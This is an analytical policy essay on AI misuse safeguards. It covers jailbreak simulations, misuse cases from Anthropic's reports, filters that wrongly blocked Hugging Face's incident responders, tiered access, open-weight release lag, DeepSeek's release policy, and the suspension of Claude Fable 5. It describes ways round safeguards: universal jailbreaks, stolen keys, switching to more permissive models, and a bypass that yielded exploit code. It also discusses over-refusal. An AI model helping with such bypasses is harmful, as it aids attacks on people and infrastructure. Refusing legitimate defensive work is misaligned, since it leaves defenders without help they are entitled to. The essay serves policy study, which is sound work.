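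Two of the assumptions are especially questionable. The first is that the number of attempts stays fixed, however easy the AI model makes a project. The second is that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, which leaves out the possibility that it helps people do something they could never have done alone.

### One month to respond

After a model is released, far more people look for ways around its safeguards than any red team could include. The developer in the safety case therefore keeps testing for as long as the model is available. If the developer forecasts from these tests that the risk will exceed a chosen threshold, it has one month to bring the risk back down by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model.

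Clymer and colleagues picked one month as a placeholder and checked it with a simulation. In the simulation, novices start projects at random times, and on a set date somebody releases a universal jailbreak that completely disables the safeguards. Novices who are partway through a project keep their progress and continue at the faster pace of an unguarded model. The researchers run the simulation many times and record how the rate of successes changes.

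In the published example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because a project takes a long time to finish even with an unguarded model. A response within one month would therefore come in time. But the three-month figure depends on the example's settings, so a developer would have to repeat the analysis for each real model and type of attack.

The month also begins only when the developer recognises the danger. In the example, that leaves two months to notice the jailbreak, which is plenty if it appears on a public forum but may be too little if a few people keep it to themselves. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, but a famous one probably would.

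The rule also has a commercial weakness, because the developer would have to restrict access to a popular model, and immediately lose money, based on its own forecast. A written commitment makes it harder for the developer to reinterpret the forecast at the last minute, but someone outside the company would still have to check that the developer kept it.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

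Experiments can measure one of the model's inputs, the difference an unguarded AI model makes to a novice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

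Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

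Other results also suggest that AI models helped modestly. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them kept cells alive, compared with 55% of people without AI. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people with AI thought less of the models at the end than in the second week. Handling cells is partly a manual skill, which is easier to learn from a video than from text.

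The models seem to help more with planning. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts who used AI models to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable one, compared with people who had only the internet. In the Institute's own laboratory studies, novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern in the cell task, the only one with enough successes to check.

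In the invented example above, an unguarded model raises the number of successes almost sixfold. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.3-fold increase for the three core tasks, with an upper bound of about 2.4, so the example is probably too alarming for the models of mid-2025. But the trial covered at most 156 hours of work per person, so it is weak evidence about someone who persists for 500. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might help more or less than it did with the bench work.

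The bigger limitation is the age of the models tested. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's 2025 models were clearly below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the company no longer has clear enough evidence to say the same of its current models.

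### People the calculation leaves out

The uplift model applies best to an amateur who needs the AI model's help for months. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to apply when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, since the damage may be done before the safeguards are repaired or the user is banned. They leave such fast attacks as an open problem.

Many cyberattacks are fast. Anthropic reports that criminals using its model Claude went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A developer that takes even a day to respond is too late to help that victim, so the model's initial refusal matters most for such attacks.

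Bans are also less effective when an attacker uses someone else's account. One attacker in Anthropic's report spent about three weeks using a key stolen from a legitimate customer. When a developer shuts off a stolen key, the customer loses access and the thief moves on to another key. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that number doesn't show how many of the banned users came back.

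The September 2026 report shows that banned users can come back. In May, Anthropic's biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Investigators found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and governments, but the operator was back within days. The platform also began using another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

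This breaks one of the uplift model's assumptions, that people keep making the same requests to the same model. If a weaker safeguard is available elsewhere, no developer can impose a longer delay than it takes to switch. The stricter developer still withholds the extra ability its model has over the best poorly guarded alternative. That extra ability can matter a lot, or hardly at all if several companies' models are equally good.

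The filters had more effect in a second case, in which a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data and study design. The safeguards did not stop the researcher from getting help, but they substantially reduced how useful that help was.

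The other three cases show what the filters were never built to stop:

- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system. It took about an hour. The research aimed to weaken a virus, so the filter let it through.
- A researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and software to design new molecules from them. The stated aim was new medicines, but the same software could design paralysing agents.
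- A researcher redesigned several toxins for a national programme, and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic designed its biological filter to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These users were working scientists, some of them studying new compounds. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm, so some of these cases may not be misuse. It found the users by looking at accounts and institutions as well as individual requests.

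The same gap exists for conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and it test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. The members already had hardware and some expertise, so a calculation based on novices barely applies to them.

All this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose safeguards are in question, and the company withheld the names of institutions and countries in the biology cases. Outsiders can't check its judgements, and the evidence excludes any cases it didn't detect. Anthropic still published more than other companies had. It knew of no earlier case in which a private company had disclosed possible misuse of its own services for biological weapons.

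### When filters stop the defenders

A filter can also block someone trying to prevent harm. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which were taking part in a cybersecurity test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's engineers used AI to reconstruct what intruders had done from more than 17,000 logged events. They first tried leading hosted models, but the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The engineers then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days.

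Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that defenders can't rely on tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. In its own, milder account, the company says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises other defenders to have a capable model ready to run themselves.

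The refusals seem to have done limited harm because Hugging Face had the skill and computers to run a large model. A hospital or small firm might have neither. One incident can't show how common such refusals are, but by simple arithmetic, most people a strict filter stops will probably be honest.

In an invented example, users make 10 million requests on a sensitive subject, and 100 of them are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks only one honest request in 1,000. It therefore stops 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 honest ones, so 99% of its refusals are mistakes. That trade-off might be acceptable if each malicious request could contribute to an epidemic, but it probably isn't if most of them would lead at worst to a defaced website.

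When a filter sees only the request, making it stricter generally blocks more legitimate requests as well as more harmful ones, and making it more lenient does the reverse. Based on its toxin cases, Anthropic doubts that a filter alone can allow the benefits and prevent the harm in highly technical fields with both good and bad uses. It now restricts a wide range of biological questions on its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5, and many of the people affected must be ordinary researchers.

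### Checking the user as well as the request

Tiered access is meant to reduce both kinds of mistake by using information about the user. The public gets a model with strict filters, while people who have shown who they are and why they need broader access get fewer restrictions. European licences for explosives precursors work similarly.

In September 2026, OpenAI restricted the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as a critical cybersecurity risk. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers. It plans to expand access and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic had gone further with Project Glasswing, releasing no version of Claude Mythos Preview to the public.

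In the invented example, suppose that approved users make 30% of the honest requests but only 1% of the malicious ones. Exempting them from the filter would spare about 3,000 honest requests and let through roughly one more malicious request. However, that request would come from someone with good credentials and probably expertise, who may be able to do more damage with the answer than most of the people the filter stops.

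Good credentials are also weak evidence of a user's purpose. Several of the scientists in Anthropic's cases worked at real research institutions, and some may not have known what their work was ultimately for. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, in which thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Approved accounts can also be stolen, so the developer still has to monitor what approved users do. Anthropic wants providers to keep records of conversations for this reason, although many businesses pay for services that keep none.

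Approval favours large organisations. A well-known security company can easily prove what it does, but a volunteer who maintains a small software library may have only the code to show. Approval also takes time, so defenders have to apply before they need the model. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and an application submitted that Saturday would have helped little unless someone at the AI company was working to review it.

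## Models that anyone can download, and preparing for what they make possible

Hugging Face's engineers got around hosted models' refusals by running an open-weight model on their own computers, and an attacker can do the same.

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, people can run the model without the filters on the developer's servers. The developer can't see what they ask the model, and it has no accounts to monitor or ban. It can release a repaired version, but anyone can keep using the old one. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that a small team can remove it cheaply. They consider it harder to undo unlearning, which tries to remove a subject such as virology from the model itself. Removing the subject also takes it away from medical students.

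In the invented example of the 500-hour project, an open-weight model corresponds to the row without safeguards. It adds 0.146 expected successes a year, compared with 0.010 for a hosted model whose developer blocks each bypass within a day.

A developer can also lose control of weights without meaning to. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

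Openness has benefits. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how anyone can run and adapt the weights outside the developer's app, and how companies can keep their data to themselves. Bernardi and colleagues add that outsiders can examine open-weight models properly, and that publication spreads power over the technology more widely. They also list harms that have already happened, including fake sexual images of real people and images of child abuse.

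### How long a restriction can hold

Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by counting the months until an open-weight model matches the best closed model's score on a set of benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average at about three months in October 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report gave a range of four to eight months that December. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the models available to the public trail the frontier by a few months at most.

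The figures from Epoch and the Institute are about a year old and measure general ability rather than cyber skill, where the lag could be longer or shorter. Developers can also tune a model to popular benchmarks, so a model that matches a rival's score may still be worse at real work.

Developers can also deliberately lengthen the lag for cyberattacks. Alibaba and Tencent have released models with weakened offensive cyber abilities, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). This would leave general scores much the same and hold attackers back, at least until someone retrained one of the models to restore those abilities.

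If the lag is six months, strict safeguards on a hosted model withhold its abilities for about six months. In the invented example, daily repair prevents 0.136 expected successes a year, so it would prevent 0.068 in that time. After that, most of the people it would have stopped can use the open-weight model instead. The wait would barely delay some of them. A 500-hour project takes 25 weeks at 20 hours a week, so someone who started with the parts that need no help might find a suitable model online by the time they got stuck.

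The lag is this short because a few well-funded companies choose to release their models' weights. Without them, an attacker would have to steal a model or train one, and training would take longer to become affordable. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and a company's claim two years later that it could offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, an ability that costs $1 billion to reproduce today would cost $100 million in two years and $1 million in six. So if every company able to train a leading model kept its weights private and secure, restrictions on hosted models might remain effective for years.

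How far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones also depends on how fast the leading developers move. Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. If open-weight developers keep working in the meantime, they may gain about two months on Anthropic.

### When each release is compared with the last

Suppose a company wants to publish a model that writes convincing phishing emails. If criminals can already download five models that do this equally well, a sixth adds very little harm even though they will certainly use it, so it would be wrong to count every email it writes as extra harm. In 2024, a large group of researchers that included Kapoor and Narayanan urged people who study open-weight models to measure only this added, or marginal, risk, because many people who warned about the models had not compared them with an ordinary web search.

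Comparing a new model with existing ones is the right test for a single release decision, but it misses the risk that builds up over a long series of releases. Suppose each new model raises the expected number of successful attacks by 20% over what the existing models allow, and every developer accepts a rise of up to 25%. Every release would pass, but after ten of them the expected number would be about 6.2 times its starting level (1.2¹⁰). No developer would have approved an increase that large, and quite possibly none would have noticed it.

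The marine biologist Daniel Pauly described this kind of mistake in 1995 and called it a shifting baseline. He observed that fisheries scientists tended to judge fish stocks against the level at the start of their own careers, so each generation accepted a sea with fewer fish. Baselines can also become stricter, as when Britain's nuclear regulator lowered its dose targets because average doses had fallen.

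Developers of hosted models can drift in the same way. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the danger had changed, say so publicly, and judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but the last is a test of marginal risk, and ten companies could each pass it in turn even if together they increased the risk meaningfully.

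In conventional risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it evaluates anything, then compares the result with that criterion. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe this sequence in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and argue that emerging practices at AI companies often fit established frameworks badly or may undermine them. A rule such as "not much worse than what is already out there" fits badly because a competitor can change the criterion between evaluations. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately offer no solutions, but some are fairly obvious.

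Developers could fix the baseline at a stated date. If the limit in the example were twice the original risk, the first three releases would pass, bringing the total to 1.73 times the original, and the fourth would fail because it would raise the total to 2.07 times. Safety engineers already do something similar when they apply HSE's limit for large accidents to a whole industrial site. A more modest remedy is to record both the marginal risk of each release and the running total, so that the growth in the total is visible.

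A fixed limit, though, forces the fourth developer to hold back a model no more dangerous than the three before it, which gives every developer a reason to publish before the allowance runs out. Open-weight models also have no single operator responsible for their total risk, as an industrial site does. Unless governments agree on a limit, each developer will therefore be tracking risks that it mostly can't control.

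### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, makes some of the most popular open-weight models. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks, which for the first time stated when it would not publish a model's weights.

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The company rates each model separately in each area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). So a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at breaking into computers should get a high rating for cyberattacks.

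| Level | The model's ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models worldwide | DeepSeek analyses the risk against its "red lines", applies safeguards, considers a staged release, and gets its ethics committee's approval |
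| L3 | Equal to the leading models or better | The analysis shows a documented margin of safety below the red lines, and the committee approves |

The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). It may invite outside experts but doesn't have to.

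DeepSeek tests what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards would reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Zhao, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, 2026). It assesses the safeguards separately for its hosted service and for downloadable weights. Before publishing weights, it has to test the model with the service's filters switched off.

This is a big improvement on testing the hosted version and then publishing something much easier to misuse. It still doesn't cover everything an attacker can do, since someone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. For the most realistic test, DeepSeek's own engineers would first try hard to make a copy of the model comply with harmful requests.

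The margin of safety at L3 matters more for open weights than for a hosted model. Suppose a developer scores a dangerous ability from 0 to 100 and draws its red line at 60. A new model scores 50, and then better software tools and cleverer ways of using it add five points every six months, so it reaches the line after a year. The developer could tighten the safeguards on a hosted model at that point, but it can do nothing once the weights are public, so it has to leave enough room before release for improvements it hasn't seen yet.

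Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how large a margin it would leave below the red lines. Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists the size of that margin among the problems the whole industry has yet to solve. The red lines come from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, and DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement. Actualno also reports an October analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, so even a vague commitment to test is progress. DeepSeek had also commissioned Concordia AI to assess one of its current models, and Concordia published the results in November.

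DeepSeek sets these levels by comparing each new model with the strongest models at the time. The same ability can therefore move from L3 to L2 when a better closed model comes out, and from L2 to L1 when any company publishes a more capable open-weight model, even though the ability is just as dangerous as before. If two companies followed this policy, one could get special approval to release an L2 model, which would lower the other's slightly weaker model from L2 to L1.

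Two parts of the policy could limit this. The red lines stay the same whatever competitors do, although DeepSeek requires the analysis only from L2 upwards. According to Cheng, each risk estimate also has to record both the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. Recording both is a modest remedy for baseline drift, and it would be much stronger if a high enough cumulative contribution could block a release by itself.

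Inc. Russia reports that if DeepSeek judges the risk unacceptable, the company may delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities. It can still sell access to the model through its own service. That is reasonable because a hosted model is easier to control, but withholding the weights could also be good for business. Customers who want DeepSeek's best model would have to send the company their data.

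The policy's status is uncertain. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Shanghai news site Guancha, reports that on 4 December the site found the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website. The article describes the policy from copies other people had saved and gives no reason for the removal. TechNode had published its summary, with a link to the document, about two hours earlier. DeepSeek might have taken the document down to correct it, or because it had second thoughts. The document only summarised an internal policy, so its removal doesn't show that DeepSeek has abandoned the policy, but outsiders now have less to hold the company to.

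The Chinese government could also restrict publication. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, but said it would simplify approval for open-source technology. DeepSeek and MiniMax have since registered and completed the open release of models, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. The controls are meant to keep strategic technology in China, and officials seem to want Chinese open-weight models to do well abroad. But the government could later add a safety condition to registration.

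### Stopping the spread or using the delay

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, argued in a 2025 paper that governments should stop dangerous models from spreading at all. They compare such models with fissile material and with chemical and biological weapons, which rival powers have cooperated to keep from terrorists because any of those powers could be attacked. In their view, attackers would have the advantage in biology even if everyone had the same model, because a pathogen can spread much faster than anyone can develop and distribute a treatment.

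Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, summarises their plan in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard the weights of dangerous models, and hosted models would have strong safeguards.

Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind this. She agrees that AI could make mass attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. But she thinks restricting access indefinitely would be ineffective and bad for freedom, because any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to achieve. Governments can keep track of the few companies that train the largest models, but someone who wants help making smallpox needs only a model that is good enough. An ability that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming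 chip a couple of years later.

She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would rather use the delay to prepare. An "adaptation buffer" is the period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but most attackers can't do it yet. Better forecasts make the buffer start earlier, and a limited delay before open release makes it end later. Toner favours both and objects only to treating restriction as the permanent solution.

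In the invented example, what governments do with the delay can matter more than the delay itself. The six-month restriction prevented 0.068 expected successes, a one-time benefit. Suppose governments use those six months to prepare defences that halve every attacker's chance of success, and that the defences would not have been ready without the delay. When the open-weight model arrives, expected successes are about 0.089 a year instead of 0.177, and this benefit continues every year. The defences also work against attackers who never use AI.

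Bernardi and colleagues classify defences into three kinds by the point at which they act, and each kind corresponds to one term in the basic calculation of expected harm. Their examples for attacks on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, fit as follows.

| Kind of measure | What it mainly reduces | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid | Attempts | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders, better detection of intruders |
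| Defend | The chance of success | AI tools for defenders, networks that share information about attacks |
| Remedy | The harm per success | Backup equipment, plans for rapid repair, compensation |

Halving all three terms cuts the expected harm to an eighth. Controls on chemicals and other materials count as avoidance in this scheme, because they deny people something they need for the attack. Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme to help people think of more measures, and don't claim that these particular ones are worthwhile.

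Kapoor and Narayanan also prefer resilience, mostly because they think nonproliferation is brittle. If a country relies on keeping models scarce, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could undo the policy, and the damage would be worse if the country had neglected its other defences. Measures spread across hospitals, software companies and laboratories don't all depend on a single assumption.

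Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is the history of fuzzers and similar tools for finding software flaws. Defenders benefited more from these free tools than attackers did, because they had better access to the systems being tested and the cyberdefence industry paid for much of the development. They admit that the early internet went through a bad period, when 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline, and they expect another difficult transition with AI, especially for schools, hospitals and small public agencies.

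The precedent is good for software but much weaker for biology, where defenders can't find a flaw in the human immune system and distribute a fix to everyone. With the older tools, a skilled person also still had to do much of the work of turning a flaw into an attack, whereas the newest AI models can do some of that work.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have a stronger case than a lag of a few months suggests. Chip controls can't stop anyone from running a model that is already online, but they do limit how many companies can train the next one. If all of those companies also kept their weights private, the spread would depend on how fast the cost of training fell, and it might take years. But a single company in one country could end this by publishing its weights. Toner herself thinks chip controls are more realistic when they limit who can build the largest computing clusters.

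The two camps agree on more than their slogans imply. Toner wants to delay open release for a while, and Kapoor and Narayanan grant that restricting access may help in the short run, but all three doubt that restrictions can last. Anyone who believes in Bostrom's vulnerable world will find this unsatisfying, since even excellent defences might fail against a sufficiently deadly and easy technology. Toner doesn't promise that defences would succeed, and she is pessimistic about how society would fare if AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years.

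### What can be ready in time

If everything goes well, vendors could just about fix software flaws, and organisations install the fixes, within the lag. The vendors that Project Zero dealt with in 2021 took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw, and organisations in 2025 took a median of 43 days to finish installing fixes for flaws that attackers were known to be using. That adds up to about three months, the shortest estimate of the lag. But organisations fully repaired only about a quarter of the flaws known to be in use by attackers. Project Glasswing gave makers of important software a similar head start, and large companies made far better use of it than volunteers did.

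A government with six months could pay people to check and repair the most widely used open-source software, and could help hospitals and power companies take old equipment off the public internet, but it could not replace that equipment. Toner would begin by warning the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they are likely to face and helping them change their practices, though she concedes that this may be extremely difficult. Money also goes more readily to organizations that already have a security team. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's grants for cyberdefence important but insufficient, and want the same kind of testing for schools, small businesses and local government.

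Measures against biological attacks include some that must be in place beforehand, such as screening DNA orders, and others that begin afterward. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence would then have to find a careless supplier or make the DNA without one.

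Companies can update the screening software quickly. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software missed many of them. They privately told the software's makers, most of whom improved their products before the researchers published in October 2025. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

It takes much longer to make every seller use such software. An American rule that covered buyers with federal research money was just taking effect in May 2025 when a new administration ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. A seller that doesn't screen is also the obvious choice for an attacker.

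Stockpiles also have to exist before an attack, and the obstacle is usually money rather than science. In early 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, although officials had estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. A government could close much of that gap within a year or two if it were willing to pay for masks it might never use. The masks would protect people against a new pathogen as well as a known one, so they are a good purchase even when nobody can specify the threat.

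Detection systems help only if they are running when an outbreak starts. Many countries began testing sewage for the coronavirus during the pandemic, and the same samples can reveal other pathogens. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the American sewage-testing programme from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

Nobody can develop a vaccine against an unknown pathogen before the attack. In 2020 the United States first authorised a coronavirus vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Those 11 months should be compared with the speed of the epidemic rather than with the lag, because development starts only after the outbreak begins. The ability to design, test and manufacture a vaccine quickly has to be ready beforehand.

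In May 2025 the American health department put $500 million into a project for broadly protective vaccines, including one against many strains of flu, which is among the measures Toner suggests. But in August it cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although some of the vaccines developed fastest during the pandemic used mRNA.

These decisions weaken the claim that resilience has no single point of failure. Screening, sewage testing and vaccine research are less independent than they look. In the United States all three depend heavily on federal money and rules, and one administration reconsidered all of them within a few months. Two safety systems that share a sensor have the same weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this when they ask why governments have neglected resilience. Resilience needs many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, which the US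 government does badly, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with an order.

Toner argued that the buffer for one biological danger had already begun by early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Even with a lag of eight months, downloadable models would have reached roughly the same general ability by the end of that year. The laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 found no clear benefit to novices from the models of the time, so the early end of that buffer may have done little damage. The closed models of late 2026 are much stronger, and Anthropic can no longer rule out that its own would meaningfully help a sophisticated user. If the lag has not changed and developers do not withhold the weights, people will be able to download similar models by the summer of 2027. That leaves time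 to update screening software and order masks, but probably not to pass a screening law and build a vaccine factory.

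## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, but a developer can switch off a hosted one within hours. Anthropic did this with two models in June 2026, after the US government learned that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on one of them. No law or published agreement specified how much misuse could get past a model's safeguards before its developer had to withdraw it, so the company and the government had to settle this while the models were off.

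### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even those in the United States or employed by Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison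 (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that his own access ended at 9:59 pm.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

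Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first. That makes sense, because officials could approve its users by name, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. But returning it first also makes the original order harder to explain, because a way past Fable 5's filters is an odd reason to restrict Mythos 5, whose users were already allowed to do much of what those filters blocked.

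### The government's case

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. Administration officials later gave a partial explanation, telling reporters that Amazon had raised concerns about a jailbreak and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the fullest public account of the order at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the department that tests AI models. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

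What the government did can reasonably be defended. Anthropic said the underlying model was better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public version had been out for three days, another company had already got past its safeguards, and officials may not have known what else the method would let users do. A successful attack on a power grid might cause irreversible harm, which a few weeks without a model would not.

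But the remedy did not fit that argument well. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so a restriction by nationality would have left much of the danger in place even if Anthropic had been able to apply it. The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, including some in allied countries. Its legal basis was uncertain too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls to restrict access to a model unprecedented, and a writer for the Harvard Law Review considers it unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad.

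### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic set out most of its case in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. It aimed to make bypasses either narrow or very hard to find, and to monitor use so that it could shut down any that worked. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

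Anthropic also argued that this bypass gave attackers nothing new. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. (Anthropic's first statement mentioned the flaws but not the exploit code.) When Anthropic then tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

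This argument about marginal risk is strong if the comparison is right, but it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A method that gets a powerful model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones, and Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone tested this.

Anthropic answers that the filters have a wide "safety margin". They block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets a little way past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says Amazon's method got into the margin but not past it.

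A developer that keeps a wide safety margin blocks some harmless requests, and getting one of them through counts as a jailbreak only because the developer blocked it. A rule that treated every bypass as grounds for suspension would therefore penalise more cautious developers and encourage others to block less.

### What outsiders checked

CAISI tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, CAISI, which Kessler cited as the government's source of risk assessments, thought highly of safeguards that the government had found inadequate. These positions are compatible, because safeguards can be stronger than anyone else's and still not be strong enough. Somebody has to set a limit before anyone can decide whether they are strong enough.

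The best independent evidence came a month later, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. No attack on Fable 5 met this threshold.

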